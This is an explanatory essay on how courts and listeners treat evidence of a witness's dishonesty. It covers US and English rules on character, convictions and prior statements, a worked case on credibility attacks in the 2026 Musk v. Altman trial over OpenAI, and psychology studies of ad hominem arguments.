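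Rule 404 has an exception for a witness's truthfulness, although it otherwise forbids reasoning like "he lied then, so he is probably lying now." The best justification is that testimony rests on the witness's word, and jurors are usually strangers to the witness with little else to go on. For example, jurors can judge whether an owner was careless about a beam by looking at what the owner did about it, but when a contractor testifies about whether he opened the ceiling, only he knows the answer.

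The modern exception for convictions is a milder version of an older rule. At common law, as Northeastern Law Magazine notes, felons could not testify at all. When legislatures lifted that ban, mostly in the nineteenth century, they generally let the other side use the conviction to attack the felon's credibility instead.

### Reputation, opinion and questions about particular lies

An attack on a witness's credibility is called impeachment. Under Rule 608(a), the worker's lawyer may call someone who knows the contractor, such as a site manager, to testify that he has a reputation in the trade for lying, or that in her opinion he is untruthful. She may not describe the roof report. The owner's lawyer may call a witness to vouch for the contractor's truthfulness only after the site manager has attacked it.

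The manager's testimony that the contractor is untruthful is rather weak evidence. The jurors hear her conclusion without the incidents behind it, so they can't tell whether he lied about inspections or about something trivial, and his reputation may come from one rival's story that everybody repeated. The owner's lawyer can expose some of these weaknesses by asking her about particular events. For example, if she has never heard that the contractor once lost a job by telling a client the truth, she may not know him very well.

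Under Rule 608(b), the judge may let the worker's lawyer ask the contractor about a specific act, such as "Did you sign a report on a roof you never climbed?" The lawyer needs a good-faith basis for the question, and the act has to bear on truthfulness. The jury learns of the lie if the contractor admits it, but if he denies it, the lawyer can't prove it with extrinsic evidence, which means evidence from outside the witness's own testimony, such as the signed report or the record of who had the roof key.

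The result is odd, because a known liar's denial is the kind of statement that most needs checking. The rule exists mainly to save time and avoid confusion. A dispute over the key would become a trial within the trial, about a roof that has nothing to do with the worker's injury. If the contractor lies, he risks prosecution for perjury, but that won't worry him much if he thinks nobody will pursue it.

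The ban applies only when the lawyer offers the outside evidence to show an untruthful character. In United States v. Abel (1984), a defence witness testified that the prosecution's main witness had planned to accuse Abel falsely. The Supreme Court let the prosecution bring evidence that Abel and the defence witness belonged to a secret prison gang whose members had sworn to lie for one another. The oath gave the witness a reason to lie in this case, which is usually more informative than a general tendency to lie. The judge may also let the lawyer use the roof report to contradict the contractor if he volunteers that he has never signed a report without inspecting first.

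### Convictions

A court record proves a conviction, so the court doesn't have to hear a separate dispute over whether the witness committed the crime. Rule 609 therefore lets lawyers prove convictions with evidence other than the witness's testimony. The test for admitting a conviction depends on the crime, its age and who is testifying. In the table, a "serious crime" is one punishable by death or by more than a year in prison.

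| Conviction | Witness | When the judge admits it |
|---|---|---|
| Crime of dishonesty, up to ten years old | Anyone | Always |
| Other serious crime, up to ten years old | Anyone except a defendant in a criminal trial | Unless the risk of unfair prejudice or a similar danger substantially outweighs its value |
| Other serious crime, up to ten years old | Defendant in a criminal trial | Only if its value outweighs the prejudice to the defendant |
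| Any of these, more than ten years old | Anyone | Only if its value, supported by specific facts, substantially outweighs the prejudice |

"Value" here means how much the conviction helps jurors judge the witness's truthfulness. The ten years start at the conviction or the end of any imprisonment, whichever is later.

If the contractor pleaded guilty to fraud six years ago over the roof report, the jury will hear about it, even if the offence was minor and the judge thinks the jurors will give it too much weight. This rule covers only crimes that required proof, or an admission, of a dishonest act or false statement, such as perjury, forgery and fraud. Most federal courts don't count robbery as a crime of dishonesty, since a robber can take a wallet by force without deceiving anyone.

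If the contractor instead has a four-year-old conviction for a serious assault, the judge has to weigh its value as evidence against the harm of admitting it. The conviction is weak evidence of whether he would lie about a measurement, and it might make jurors dislike him. The test still favours admitting it because he is only a witness in a civil case. It would favour exclusion if he were on trial himself.

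When deciding whether jurors may hear about a defendant's past conviction, many judges use a list of factors that goes back to Gordon v. United States (1967), an opinion by future Chief Justice Warren Burger. The factors are what the crime says about truthfulness, how old the conviction is, how closely it resembles the crime charged, how much the case depends on who is telling the truth, and how much the jury needs the defendant's account. The last two often conflict. When a trial depends on the defendant's word against the accuser's, information about his truthfulness is most useful to jurors, but they also lose the most if he decides not to testify because they would hear about the conviction.

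A resemblance between the old crime and the new charge counts against admitting the conviction. If a man on trial for robbery has a robbery conviction, the resemblance shows jurors that he robs people, which Rule 404 forbids them to consider, and hardly anything about whether he lies in court. This is consistent with the earlier advice that a past lie tells a listener more when the situation was similar, because that advice concerned similarity between the situations in which the speaker was deciding whether to lie.

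In *United States v. Martin*, prosecutors asked to use an earlier conviction against the defendant if he testified. The judge refused because the government had not met the conditions of Rule 609.

### The proposal to protect defendants who testify

On 7 May 2026 the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), the body that drafts changes to the rules, voted 7–2 to recommend adding the word "substantially" to Rule 609. When a criminal defendant testifies, judges could admit a past conviction that did not involve dishonesty only if its value as evidence substantially outweighed its prejudice to the defendant. They would still have to admit recent convictions for crimes of dishonesty. Judges would apply nearly the same test to a defendant's recent assault conviction as they already apply to convictions more than ten years old.

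The committee had reviewed the case law and found that many courts were misapplying the present test by admitting convictions that resembled the crime charged or were likely to inflame the jury. Higher courts seldom correct these mistakes, because of Luce v. United States (1984). Luce was on trial for drug offences and asked the judge to keep out an earlier drug conviction. The judge refused, Luce did not testify, and the jury convicted him. The Supreme Court held that he could not appeal against the ruling because he had not testified. Without his testimony, an appeal court could only guess what he would have said, whether the prosecutor would have used the conviction, and whether the ruling was why he stayed silent.

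In Ohler v. United States (2000), the Supreme Court held that a defendant who tells the jury about her own prior conviction, hoping to lessen its effect, loses the right to appeal the ruling that admitted it. To keep that right, she has to testify and wait for the prosecutor to bring up the conviction, which gives up the chance to lessen its effect by disclosing it first.

The committee had already rejected stronger proposals, including one to abolish Rule 609 and another to delete the part that covers crimes not involving dishonesty. It rejected the second in spring 2024 (Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, 2025). In a written submission to the committee, Bellin (2024) argued that the rule's logic fails when prosecutors use it against defendants, which is also where it does the most damage. Friedman made a similar point about the robber with a forgery conviction. The usual reply is that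 a defendant who asks jurors to believe him should not be able to pass for someone with a clean record. That argument is stronger for admitting a perjury conviction than for admitting an assault conviction.

Fourteen of the fifteen people and organisations that commented on the narrower proposal strongly supported it. The National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers called it an important step towards fairness (NACDL, 2026). The one critic objected only to a second change, which concerns the ten-year limit. Bobby Levine's *The Missing Endpoint of Rule 609(b)* points out that the rule gives judges no way to tell which convictions are more than ten years old, because it fixes when the ten years start but not when they end. Courts have used the date of the indictment, the start of the trial or the day the witness testifies. The committee chose the start of the trial, partly because that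 date would be the hardest for the parties to manipulate.

Judges have no units for measuring probative value or prejudice, so it is hard to say how much one adverb would change. The committee hoped the word would lead judges to look more carefully at convictions for violence or for crimes like the one charged.

The proposal is not yet law, so the existing test still applies. According to the Committee on Rules of Practice and Procedure's *Summary of the Report of the Judicial Conference Committee* (2026), the committee, which reviews the drafts, unanimously approved the proposal and sent it to the Judicial Conference, the federal courts' policymaking body, for September. It would then need to go to the Supreme Court and Congress. U.S. Courts' *Pending Rules and Forms Amendments* projected that it would take effect on 1 December 2027, but cautioned that projected changes may be delayed or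 withdrawn. On 20 October 2026, Bantz's *New Rule On Invoking Defendant's Past Convictions Hits Snag* (2026) reported that the Judicial Conference's senior executive arm had intervened and that the Justice Department, which had voted for the proposal in May, had abruptly withdrawn its support.

### Earlier statements that contradict the testimony

Lawyers can also challenge testimony without attacking the witness's character. Suppose the contractor told an insurance investigator a week after the accident, "I never opened that ceiling." He now testifies that he did. The two statements can't both be true, so jurors have a reason to doubt his testimony even if he has an excellent reputation. The contradiction alone doesn't prove that he lied in court. He might have lied to the investigator or confused two buildings, or the investigator might have misquoted him.

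Under Rule 613, as amended in December 2024, the witness must have a chance to explain or deny the earlier statement before a lawyer introduces outside evidence of it, unless the judge orders otherwise (American Association for Justice, *Rule Changes Effective Dec. 1, 2024*). So the worker's lawyer would ask the contractor about the remark before calling the investigator. If he admits it and explains that he was talking about the office next door, the lawyer may not need to call the investigator.

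Jurors then need to know what they may use the remark for. Hearsay is, roughly, a statement made outside the trial and offered to prove that it is true. Courts generally exclude it because nobody could cross-examine the speaker when he made it. The original drafters of the federal rules wanted to exempt all of a testifying witness's inconsistent statements, but Congress narrowed the exemption. Under the old rule, as the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Report to the Standing Committee* (2024) describes it, jurors could use such a statement as proof of what it said only if the witness had made it under oath at a formal proceeding.

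The contractor was not under oath when he made his remark to the investigator, so under the old rule the judge would have told jurors they could use it to doubt his testimony that he opened the ceiling, but not as evidence that he left it closed. Many people would find that instruction hard even to understand.

On 8 April 2026, the Supreme Court (2026) amended Rule 801(d)(1)(A) to remove the requirement that a witness's earlier inconsistent statement was made under oath at a formal proceeding. If the witness testifies and the other side can cross-examine him about the statement, the hearsay rule no longer stops jurors from using it as proof of what it says. The amendment takes effect on 1 December 2026 and applies to all cases begun after that date, and to pending cases where that is just and practicable. The proposal drew only eight public comments, which the Advisory Committee on Evidence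 Rules described as overwhelmingly positive. Supporters said the change would get rid of confusing instructions.

The difference can decide a case, because the worker may have no other evidence that the ceiling stayed closed. Suppose jurors start with an even chance that the contractor opened it. Under the old instruction, the remark could at most cancel his testimony, leaving them at 50 per cent. Under the new rule, they can consider how likely he was to tell the investigator one thing and the court the opposite. If he would be four times as likely to do that after leaving the ceiling closed as after opening it, they should put the chance that he opened it at 20 per cent.

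The main argument for the change is that the witness is in court, under oath, and lawyers can question him about both versions. He may also have made the earlier statement before anyone could pressure him. But if he denies making it, jurors have only the investigator's word, which they should judge like any other testimony. They should consider, for example, that the investigator's employer might save a lot of money if the contractor never looked.

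Rule 801 also lets jurors use some earlier statements that agree with the testimony. Repeating a story doesn't normally make it more credible, since a liar can repeat himself. But if the worker's lawyer says the contractor invented the 9 millimetres afterwards to avoid blame, pointing to that figure in his notebook from the month before the accident helps to answer her accusation. In Tome v. United States (1995), the Supreme Court held that a statement used this way must have been made before the alleged motive to lie arose. The notebook would not rule out an older motive, such as wanting to avoid a dirty job.

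### False in one thing, false in everything

Courts have applied a Latin maxim, falsus in uno, falsus in omnibus ("false in one thing, false in everything"), to lies that come to light in the testimony itself. In Siewe v. Gonzales (2007), a federal appeals court in New York traced the maxim at least to English treason trials of the late seventeenth century. Justice Joseph Story applied it in The Santissima Trinidad (1822), a dispute over cargo seized from a Spanish ship. He reasoned that when a witness gets wrong a fact he could hardly be mistaken about, it is hard to clear him of lying deliberately.

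The maxim "falsus in uno, falsus in omnibus" (false in one thing, false in everything) applies only when jurors find that a witness deliberately lied about something important, so an honest mistake over a date does not count. The mandatory form requires jurors to reject everything else the witness said, although Georgia long had a statute that let them use testimony corroborated by other evidence. The permissive form, which is usual in American courts that still use the maxim, lets jurors reject all of the testimony or accept the parts they believe.

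John Henry Wigmore, who wrote the leading American treatise on evidence in the early twentieth century, thought the maxim "false in one thing, false in everything" was worthless. He called the stricter versions "absolutely false as a maxim of life", since people who lie about one thing often tell the truth about another. He thought the permissive version only tells jurors what they may do anyway. He also complained that lawyers used mistakes in the wording of the instruction to win new trials over trivial points.

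The mandatory form of the rule fits badly with probability theory because it gives the rest of a liar's testimony a likelihood ratio of exactly 1. In the previous section's main example, the known liar's word still raised belief from 50 to 75 per cent, but a juror under the mandatory rule would have to stay at 50. If an independent witness with a likelihood ratio of 5 then supported the claim, this juror would reach 83 per cent instead of 94.

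The mandatory rule does even more harm when a liar admits something against his own interest. Suppose the contractor lies in court about the date of his visit, then admits under questioning that he never opened the ceiling. The admission may be the best evidence in the trial, but the rule would require jurors to ignore it.

The permissive instruction lets jurors consider why the witness lied. A woman who saw a car hit a cyclist may lie about who was with her that evening because she was having an affair, but that gives her no reason to lie about the colour of the car. If she lied about how fast the car was going because her brother was driving it, jurors should also doubt her when she says that the cyclist had no lights. A lie told in the same testimony is often more informative than an old conviction, because the oath and the audience are the same, and often the motive as well. But the instruction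 gives jurors no guidance on how much to discount the rest of the testimony, so they may still reject all of it over a lie that should have reduced the witness's credibility only slightly.

The maxim still matters a good deal in American immigration cases, where people seeking asylum often have little evidence beyond their own account. In Siewe, the court held that one false document, or one instance of false testimony, can discredit the rest of an applicant's uncorroborated evidence. It also recognised exceptions, such as lies told to escape persecution. A man who used a forged passport to get past police who were hunting him may have no such reason to lie to an immigration judge, and the forgery fits his story. But the federal appeals court in Chicago called the doctrine discredited in Kadia v. Gonzales (2007).

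Under the REAL ID Act of 2005, immigration judges consider all the circumstances and may count a falsehood against an applicant whether or not it is central to the claim. They don't have to give a lie about an airline ticket the same weight as a lie about being tortured, and doing so would usually be a mistake.

### Bad character and lies in England and Wales

The law of England and Wales gives jurors more room to reason from character than American law does. The Criminal Justice Act 2003 defines bad character as misconduct, or a disposition towards it, outside the facts of the present case. Prosecutors can use evidence of a defendant's bad character if it fits one of seven "gateways". One gateway covers evidence relevant to an important issue between prosecution and defence, which can include whether the defendant tends to commit crimes of the kind charged. American prosecutors generally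 cannot use that inference. Another gateway applies when the defendant attacks someone else's character. Under either of these two gateways, the judge must exclude the evidence if it would make the trial too unfair.

The same Act lets prosecutors raise a defendant's "propensity to be untruthful". In R v Hanson (2005), the Court of Appeal held that this is not the same as a propensity to be dishonest. A shoplifter is dishonest but may never have said anything false. A previous conviction is likely to show untruthfulness only if the defendant told lies in committing the crime, or if he pleaded not guilty and gave an account that the jury must have disbelieved. A man who sold fake tickets would meet this test, and a burglar whose jury rejected his alibi might, but a burglar who confessed at once would not.

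The English court looks for actual lies, whereas American judges applying Rule 609 look at the legal elements of the crime. The English approach gives jurors more relevant information and sometimes lets in crimes that an American judge wouldn't count as dishonest. The court in Hanson also warned prosecutors against using bad character to bolster a weak case.

Two years later, in R v Campbell, the Court of Appeal doubted that a defendant's untruthfulness is usually an important issue. Lord Phillips, the Lord Chief Justice, reasoned that a guilty defendant may well lie even if he has no history of lying, and that an innocent one will probably tell the truth even if he has lied in the past. He thought untruthfulness would normally be important only when lying was part of the crime charged, as in fraud. Friedman's argument about the robber leads to the same conclusion.

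In an English criminal trial, people other than the defendant get more protection than American witnesses do. Unless all the parties agree, a lawyer needs the judge's permission to bring up their bad character. The evidence must either be necessary background or have substantial value on an important issue in the case. If the owner were on trial over the worker's injury and the contractor testified for the prosecution, the defence would have a strong case for raising the roof report, because so much depends on whether the contractor inspected the beam. With the judge's permission, the defence could prove the false report even if he denied it.

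English judges also warn jurors about lies that a defendant tells about the crime itself. In R v Lucas (1981), the Court of Appeal held that a defendant's lie could support an accomplice's testimony against her only if it was deliberate, concerned an important issue, and was told because she knew she was guilty and feared the truth. Evidence from someone other than the accomplice also had to prove the lie, since otherwise he would be corroborating himself.

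Judges have since adapted this into a general warning to jurors, known as the Lucas direction, that a lie does not by itself prove guilt, because innocent people sometimes lie out of shame or panic, to protect someone, or to strengthen a true defence. Jurors may use the lie to support the prosecution's case only if they are sure that the defendant lied deliberately and had no innocent reason to.

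Suppose a man falsely tells the police that he was at home during a robbery. Perhaps 60 in 100 guilty men in his position would tell this lie, and 15 in 100 innocent ones. The likelihood ratio is 4, which raises a 20 per cent probability of guilt to 50 per cent, so the lie is important evidence but far from proof. If the jury then learns that he spends that evening every week with a married woman, an innocent man in his position might be just as likely to lie as a guilty one. The ratio would then be 1, and the lie should not change the jury's estimate of his guilt.

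### Reasons of accuracy and reasons of fairness

Some of these rules exist to help juries reach the right answer, and others to treat people decently even if verdicts become less accurate. One way to tell them apart is to imagine jurors who always give evidence the weight it deserves. Jackson's worry about character evidence would not apply to such jurors, and they would not need the warning in Lucas. A judge might still stop a long dispute about the roof key to save time. Many people would also still object to convicting a man of one robbery largely because he had committed another. They think that he should answer only for what he did this time, and that he has already served his sentence for the earlier crime.

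A defendant's right to testify, which the Supreme Court recognised as constitutional in Rock v. Arkansas (1987), would matter even if he had nothing useful to say, but his testimony can also help the jury. If an innocent man stays silent to hide an old assault conviction, the jury never hears his account, which may include an alibi that somebody could have checked. Excluding the conviction can therefore make the verdict more accurate, even though jurors know less about him.

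The fairness reasons matter little to the owner choosing a contractor. Nobody has a right to the flooring job, and the owner is free to ask about the roof report, look at the signed copy, and call the caretaker who had the key. The accuracy reasons still apply, because the owner can overreact to an assault conviction as easily as a juror can. An employer deciding whether to dismiss someone for theft is closer to a court's position, and might reasonably refuse to count an unrelated lie from ten years ago.

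Fairness sometimes requires a court to let jurors hear more about a witness. In Davis v. Alaska (1974), the main witness in a trial over a stolen safe was a teenager on probation for burglary. State law kept juvenile records confidential, and the trial judge would not let the defence mention his. The Supreme Court reversed Davis's conviction because the boy might have accused him to turn suspicion away from himself or to stay on good terms with the police, and Davis had a right to raise that possibility before the jury. Under Giglio v. United States (1972), prosecutors must also tell the defence about important evidence that undermines their own witnesses, such as a promise not to prosecute someone in return for testimony, because the defence might not otherwise learn of it.

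## A worked case: the attack on a witness's honesty in Musk v. Altman, 2026

In spring 2026 a federal jury in Oakland, California, spent three weeks on Musk v. Altman, a lawsuit over the AI company OpenAI. Lawyers on each side attacked the honesty of the other side's main witness.

Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever were among the founders of OpenAI, which started as a nonprofit in 2015. Musk donated $38 million and left the board in 2018. OpenAI later set up a for-profit arm, and Microsoft invested $13 billion. Musk accused Altman, the chief executive, and Brockman of stealing a charity to enrich themselves. According to DW, he wanted OpenAI and Microsoft to pay OpenAI's nonprofit about $150 billion, OpenAI to become a nonprofit again, and both men to lose their posts.

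To win, Musk first had to prove that his gifts had created a charitable trust. As Local News Matters' *In the hands of humans* explains, a gift for a charity's general purposes doesn't create such a trust, but a gift for a specific purpose may. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers gave the example of a gift to a hospital for research on a particular disease. Musk said he had given his money specifically for safe, open-source AI that would benefit humanity, while OpenAI said he had given general support.

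Jurors heard from more than 20 witnesses, including all four of these founders. The others included Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer; Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, former board members; and Bret Taylor, the current board chair.

### The attack on Altman

Musk's lead lawyer, Steven Molo, began his cross-examination by asking Altman, "Are you completely trustworthy?" Altman said he believed so. Daily Journal's *Musk lawyer presses Altman on honesty in OpenAI trial testimony* (2026) reports that he also conceded telling the occasional lie and hearing people call him a liar. *Elon Musk Had 'Hair-Raising' Idea of Passing OpenAI On to His Kids* prints an exchange in which he denied lying to advance his business interests.

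Molo cited eight witnesses, including Musk, who said that Altman had misled or lied to others (The Straits Times, *Musk’s failed court attack on OpenAI could leave lasting scars*). The Mendocino Voice (2026) names four former colleagues who said so under oath at the trial: Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley. Much of their evidence concerned November 2023, when the board fired Altman for not being "consistently candid" and took him back within a week. Toner testified that the board had acted on "a pattern of behavior" rather than a single cause (Click2Houston, 2026).

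*Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes the most specific accusation, which Murati made in a video deposition (sworn testimony recorded outside the courtroom). Murati said Altman had told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new AI model to bypass an internal safety board. When a lawyer asked whether she believed Altman was telling the truth, she said no.

Murati knew at first hand what Altman had said to her. The lawyers or their messages could settle whether they had cleared the model. Even if they had not, Altman lied only if he knew that, and he could have misunderstood them. Murati's "no" gave jurors her belief about whether he had lied, but they still needed her reasons for it.

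Molo also challenged Altman's 2023 statement to a Senate committee that he had no equity in OpenAI. Altman did not tell the committee about an indirect interest he held through his investment in another company. His statement may have been true but incomplete. Whether it was deceptive depends on what he thought the question covered and what he meant the senators to believe.

As Molo named more people and government bodies that he thought Altman had lied to, the judge reminded jurors that "lawyers' questions are not evidence." They could use Murati's deposition, but not an accusation they had heard only in Molo's questions. A lawyer who asks about a past lie usually has to accept the witness's denial, so jurors often hear such accusations only in questions.

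In his closing argument, Molo told the jury, "If you don't believe him, they cannot win."

### The defence, and the attack on Musk

Altman testified that he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson." He blamed his firing on misunderstandings and said, "I was not trying to deceive the board," according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. He doubted that a lack of candour was the board's full reason, and pointed out that it had asked him to come back the next morning. He said he was unaware of what the four former colleagues had said about him, but that he disagreed with it.

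Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI official, testified that Altman had been honest with him in all their direct dealings. This is first-hand evidence, but it doesn't rule out much. Murati had described Altman as saying "one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person." Someone who heard only one version might never notice, so Achiam and Murati could both be right about their own experiences.

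Taylor testified that Altman had been forthright about his conflicts of interest, which mattered because Altman had invested in companies that did business with OpenAI. Taylor said Altman had sent a note listing his conflicts before the board updated its policy on them. The note is useful because anyone can compare it with a list of Altman's investments. But Taylor joined the board only after Altman's return in late 2023, so he had not seen how Altman treated the earlier board.

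OpenAI's lawyers pointed out that the vast majority of the company's staff had signed a letter calling for Altman's reinstatement. The letter is good evidence that they wanted him back, but they could have had many reasons besides his candour. OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, told reporters that Musk's team had resorted to "character assassination" instead of showing evidence for their claims. His objection is strong against accusations unrelated to Musk's gifts, such as those from nearly 15 years earlier about Altman's first company, but weaker where Altman asked jurors to take his word for what he and Musk had agreed.

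Savitt's side attacked Musk just as hard. Musk owns a competing AI company, xAI, and the defence said he had sued out of jealousy after failing to get control of OpenAI. According to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026), OpenAI's lawyers highlighted messages that appeared to show Musk trying to poach the company's staff while he was still on its board. The messages also appeared to show that Shivon Zilis, a board member and the mother of four of his children, kept him informed after he left.

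The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported during the first week that Savitt also suggested Musk's testimony about a 2018 term sheet, a summary of the deal on offer to investors, differed from what he had said earlier under oath. This challenge was more relevant to the case than most of the others, because what Musk read in 2018 bears on how early he knew about the for-profit plans. *Elon Musk's 7 biggest stumbles on the stand at OpenAI trial* describes how Musk testified that he never loses his temper, then raised his voice at OpenAI's lawyer. Jurors could see that contradiction for themselves, but they could learn little from it about what happened at OpenAI.

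### What rested on Altman's word

Several important points depended heavily on Altman's testimony. He said that neither he nor the other founders had ever promised Musk not to create a for-profit arm. He said he had kept Musk informed of OpenAI's plans until Musk started a rival company. He also described his own motives, which nobody else could observe directly.

Other points rested on records, which showed jurors when Musk gave money, when Microsoft invested and when Musk sued. Jurors also saw a journal from OpenAI's early days in which Brockman wrote that it would be "morally bankrupt" to start a for-profit and cut Musk out. He wrote that entry long before the lawsuit, so its value as evidence doesn't depend on how honest he or Altman was on the stand. The lawyers could still argue about what he meant.

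One exchange of messages combined the two. Musk had texted Altman that Microsoft's $10 billion investment of 2023 was a "bait and switch," and Altman had answered, "I agree it feels bad." Those words are on record, and Molo treated them as damaging, but jurors had to decide how far to believe Altman's testimony that he was only trying to calm Musk down. That explanation also hurt Altman, because Molo had asked him whether he tells people what they want to hear.

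Altman also offered an argument that jurors could assess without trusting him. Molo suggested that OpenAI could have raised its money from philanthropists, noting that Stanford had raised $3 billion. Altman replied that he could never have raised $200 billion for a nonprofit through donations. The nonprofit's stake in the for-profit is now worth roughly that much. Anyone can look up what the largest charities raise and compare it with that figure, so his record for honesty has no bearing on the comparison. Jurors might still ask whether OpenAI needed so much.

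Molo's closing line was logically too strong, because Musk had to prove his case. Suppose a juror thought, from the documents alone, that there was a 40 per cent chance that Musk had given his money for a specific purpose. If the juror then gave Altman's denial no weight, the estimate would stay at 40 per cent. Disbelieving Altman could decide the case only if Musk's other evidence was already strong enough and Altman's word was the main evidence against it. Molo's line implied that the defence depended on Altman's word, and Savitt implied the same about Musk's case when he told reporters that everything except Musk's own testimony supported the defence.

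Some of the alleged deceptions also resembled the situation in court more closely than others. The closest was the board members' complaint that Altman had been less than candid with people entitled to oversee him, since Musk was complaining about how Altman had treated a donor and fellow founder. But Altman testified under oath, in public, and in front of a lawyer with a stack of documents. He also stood to lose his job, and any defendant in that position would want to deny having made a promise. Jurors therefore had reason to look for records even before they heard from any accuser.

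### Whether eight accusers are eight sources

The number of accusers is uncertain. DW counted seven former OpenAI officials who called Altman untrustworthy, as well as a former board member who spoke of a "toxic culture of lying." The total matters less than how many of them had separate grounds for what they said.

Some of the accusations had a common origin. Toner testified that a starting point for the board's decision was Sutskever contacting her to confide his concerns (Fortune, 2026). When she described a "pattern", she was using a phrase the board had used together. Jurors therefore can't count the same pattern as three separate discoveries when Sutskever, Toner and McCauley all describe it. They can count separately anything Altman told each witness directly. Sutskever said he had collected examples of Altman's failings for more than a year, and the weight of those examples depends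 on how many he saw himself. Murati's account of the safety board described a conversation she had herself.

Overlap among accusations can greatly reduce their combined weight. Suppose jurors think there is a 20 per cent chance that an executive often misleads colleagues, and each independent accusation has a likelihood ratio of 2. Eight independent accusations would raise that probability to 98 per cent. If five of the eight accusers were only repeating what the other three had told them, it would rise to 67 per cent.

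Many of the accusers also had their own interests. Musk was the plaintiff and a competitor, and Murati now runs another AI company. Molo also cited Dario and Daniela Amodei, who left OpenAI and co-founded its rival Anthropic. Toner and McCauley lost their board seats when Altman returned, but that can't explain why the board had accused him of a lack of candour before then. Altman's supporters were no more impartial, since Achiam and Taylor both hold positions at OpenAI.

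Molo also chose which critics to cite. Altman has worked with many people, and a lawyer could probably find critics of any prominent executive. But these critics included board members and senior executives, who were better placed than most staff to compare what he told different people. A juror would want to know how many others with similar access had no complaint.

### A verdict about dates

The jurors never had to answer any of this, because on 18 May they took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. He had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, the claim that the defendants had profited unfairly. He sued OpenAI on 5 August 2024, so the first claim failed if he knew, or should have known, before 5 August 2021 that he had it. For the second claim, the date was 5 August 2022.

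Musk said that Microsoft's investments in 2019 and 2021 had not troubled him, and that he recognised the breach only with the 2023 deal. His "bait and switch" text fits that account. Microsoft's lawyer challenged it by repeatedly citing a September 2020 tweet in which Musk said that Microsoft had "captured" OpenAI. The judge had earlier refused to end the case on this point because the two sides disagreed about the facts, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026).

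The jury was advisory, so the judge could have decided differently. She accepted its finding and said that a substantial amount of evidence supported it, Gold and Delouya reported for CNN. MLex's *Jury in Musk, OpenAI trial files verdict form with US court* (2026) notes that jurors answered only two of the form's eight questions. It also says they found that the defendants did not breach the trust, but the jurors left that question blank.

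So the verdict is no evidence of whether Altman lied or told the truth. It also doesn't show that jurors disbelieved Musk. They may have thought he knew about his claims earlier than he said, or they may have believed him and decided that he *should* have known earlier. Both sides later claimed more than the verdict supports. Savitt said the jury had found Musk's stories to be "stories, not facts," while Musk wrote that the only question was when Altman and Brockman had stolen the charity.

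A listener can save a lot of effort by looking for such a decisive point first. If the warehouse floor put 25 kilonewtons on each metre of the rusted beam instead of 10, the peak bending moment would be 112.5 kilonewton-metres, more than the 90 the beam could take when new. The owner could then reject the plan without deciding whether the contractor ever measured the steel.

The testimony may still matter to investors. James Rubinowitz, a trial lawyer quoted in The Straits Times, expected institutional investors to study the transcript and assess Altman's credibility before buying shares in OpenAI. They can't use a time limit to avoid that question, and they would have to sort the accusations much as a juror would.

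Musk immediately said he would appeal. He would normally have to wait for a decision on the lawsuit's other claims, mainly about competition, which are still undecided. On 19 May he asked the judge for a separate final judgment that would let him appeal sooner. As of Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* (2026), a review of the case written some time after 10 August, she had not granted it and he had not filed a notice of appeal. xAI's appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, concerns a different lawsuit, about trade secrets, as International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) reports. On 26 November, Infobae's *Un juez fijó para marzo el juicio de las empresas de Musk* (2026) still reported only that Musk had said he would appeal.

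## How jurors and other listeners use evidence of dishonesty

A listener who learns that a speaker once lied should usually trust the speaker's unsupported claims somewhat less, but judge checkable evidence as before. Psychologists have studied how closely people follow this standard, using short everyday arguments and mock trials. People judged the everyday arguments fairly sensibly, but mock jurors often used a criminal record in ways the judge had forbidden.

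### Personal attacks in ordinary argument

Frans van Eemeren, Bart Garssen and Bert Meuffels (2009) asked people how reasonable they found various personal attacks in short dialogues. The three belong to a school of argument theory, pragma-dialectics, which treats a fallacy as a breach of the rules of discussion. One rule forbids stopping another person from putting forward a view. Every attack in the dialogues broke this rule because it came just as someone was first stating a view.

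*Why Are We Convinced by the Ad Hominem Argument?* (Oaksford and Hahn, 2013) reports that participants rated three kinds of personal attack as less reasonable than a reply that broke no rule. They rated direct abuse as the least reasonable, then accusations of self-interest, then accusations that the speaker does what he criticizes. They judged the attacks more strictly in scientific discussions than in domestic or political ones.

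But an attack can be unreasonable in a discussion and still give the listener a good reason to change their mind. Oaksford and Hahn therefore measured belief instead. They gave 32 psychology students 16 short dialogues. In one, a person who has heard a man praise Ford cars strongly believes that Fords drive better. A friend replies that the man doesn't know the first thing about cars. The students rated how convinced the first person should be now, and later how convinced that person had been before the reply. Across all the dialogues, average belief in the absent speaker's claim fell from 50 per cent to 37 per cent.

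For comparison, the researchers included a dialogue that broke no rule, and it is the closest to the problem of the known liar. A scientist says that her research has always been honest, and the other speaker replies that she has twice been caught tampering with her results. When the first speaker had strongly believed in her integrity, the students put that belief at 77 per cent before the reply and 54 per cent after it. In the matching dialogue about Fords, belief fell from 66 per cent to 51. Overall, the attacks that broke the rule lowered belief about as much as the one that didn't.

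The experiment was small and used only one topic for each kind of attack. The friend also says outright that the claim is false, which may have caused part of the fall.

Bhatia and Oaksford (2015), in *Discounting testimony with the argument ad hominem*, ran their own version of van Eemeren's experiment, again measuring changes in belief. They found that people were very sensitive to whether an attack was relevant as evidence, and that the rules of discussion couldn't explain the results. They think it highly unlikely that jurors could suppress this sensitivity when a judge tells them to ignore a witness's bad character. They base this prediction on everyday arguments, but the jury experiments give it some support.

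Neither result shows whether people change their beliefs by the right amount. In *Because Hitler did it!*, Harris, Hsu and Madsen (2012) tested this with the argument that a policy must be bad because Hitler supported it. Suppose someone thinks that Hitler supported 60 in 100 bad policies and 30 in 100 good ones. For that person, his support is weak evidence that a policy is bad, with a likelihood ratio of 2. In two experiments, the researchers asked participants for their own probabilities and calculated how convincing they should find the argument. In a third, the researchers supplied the frequencies. Participants' ratings matched the calculations well in all three. The experiments tested only how people combine the probabilities they already hold, so participants could still have been badly wrong about Hitler's policies.

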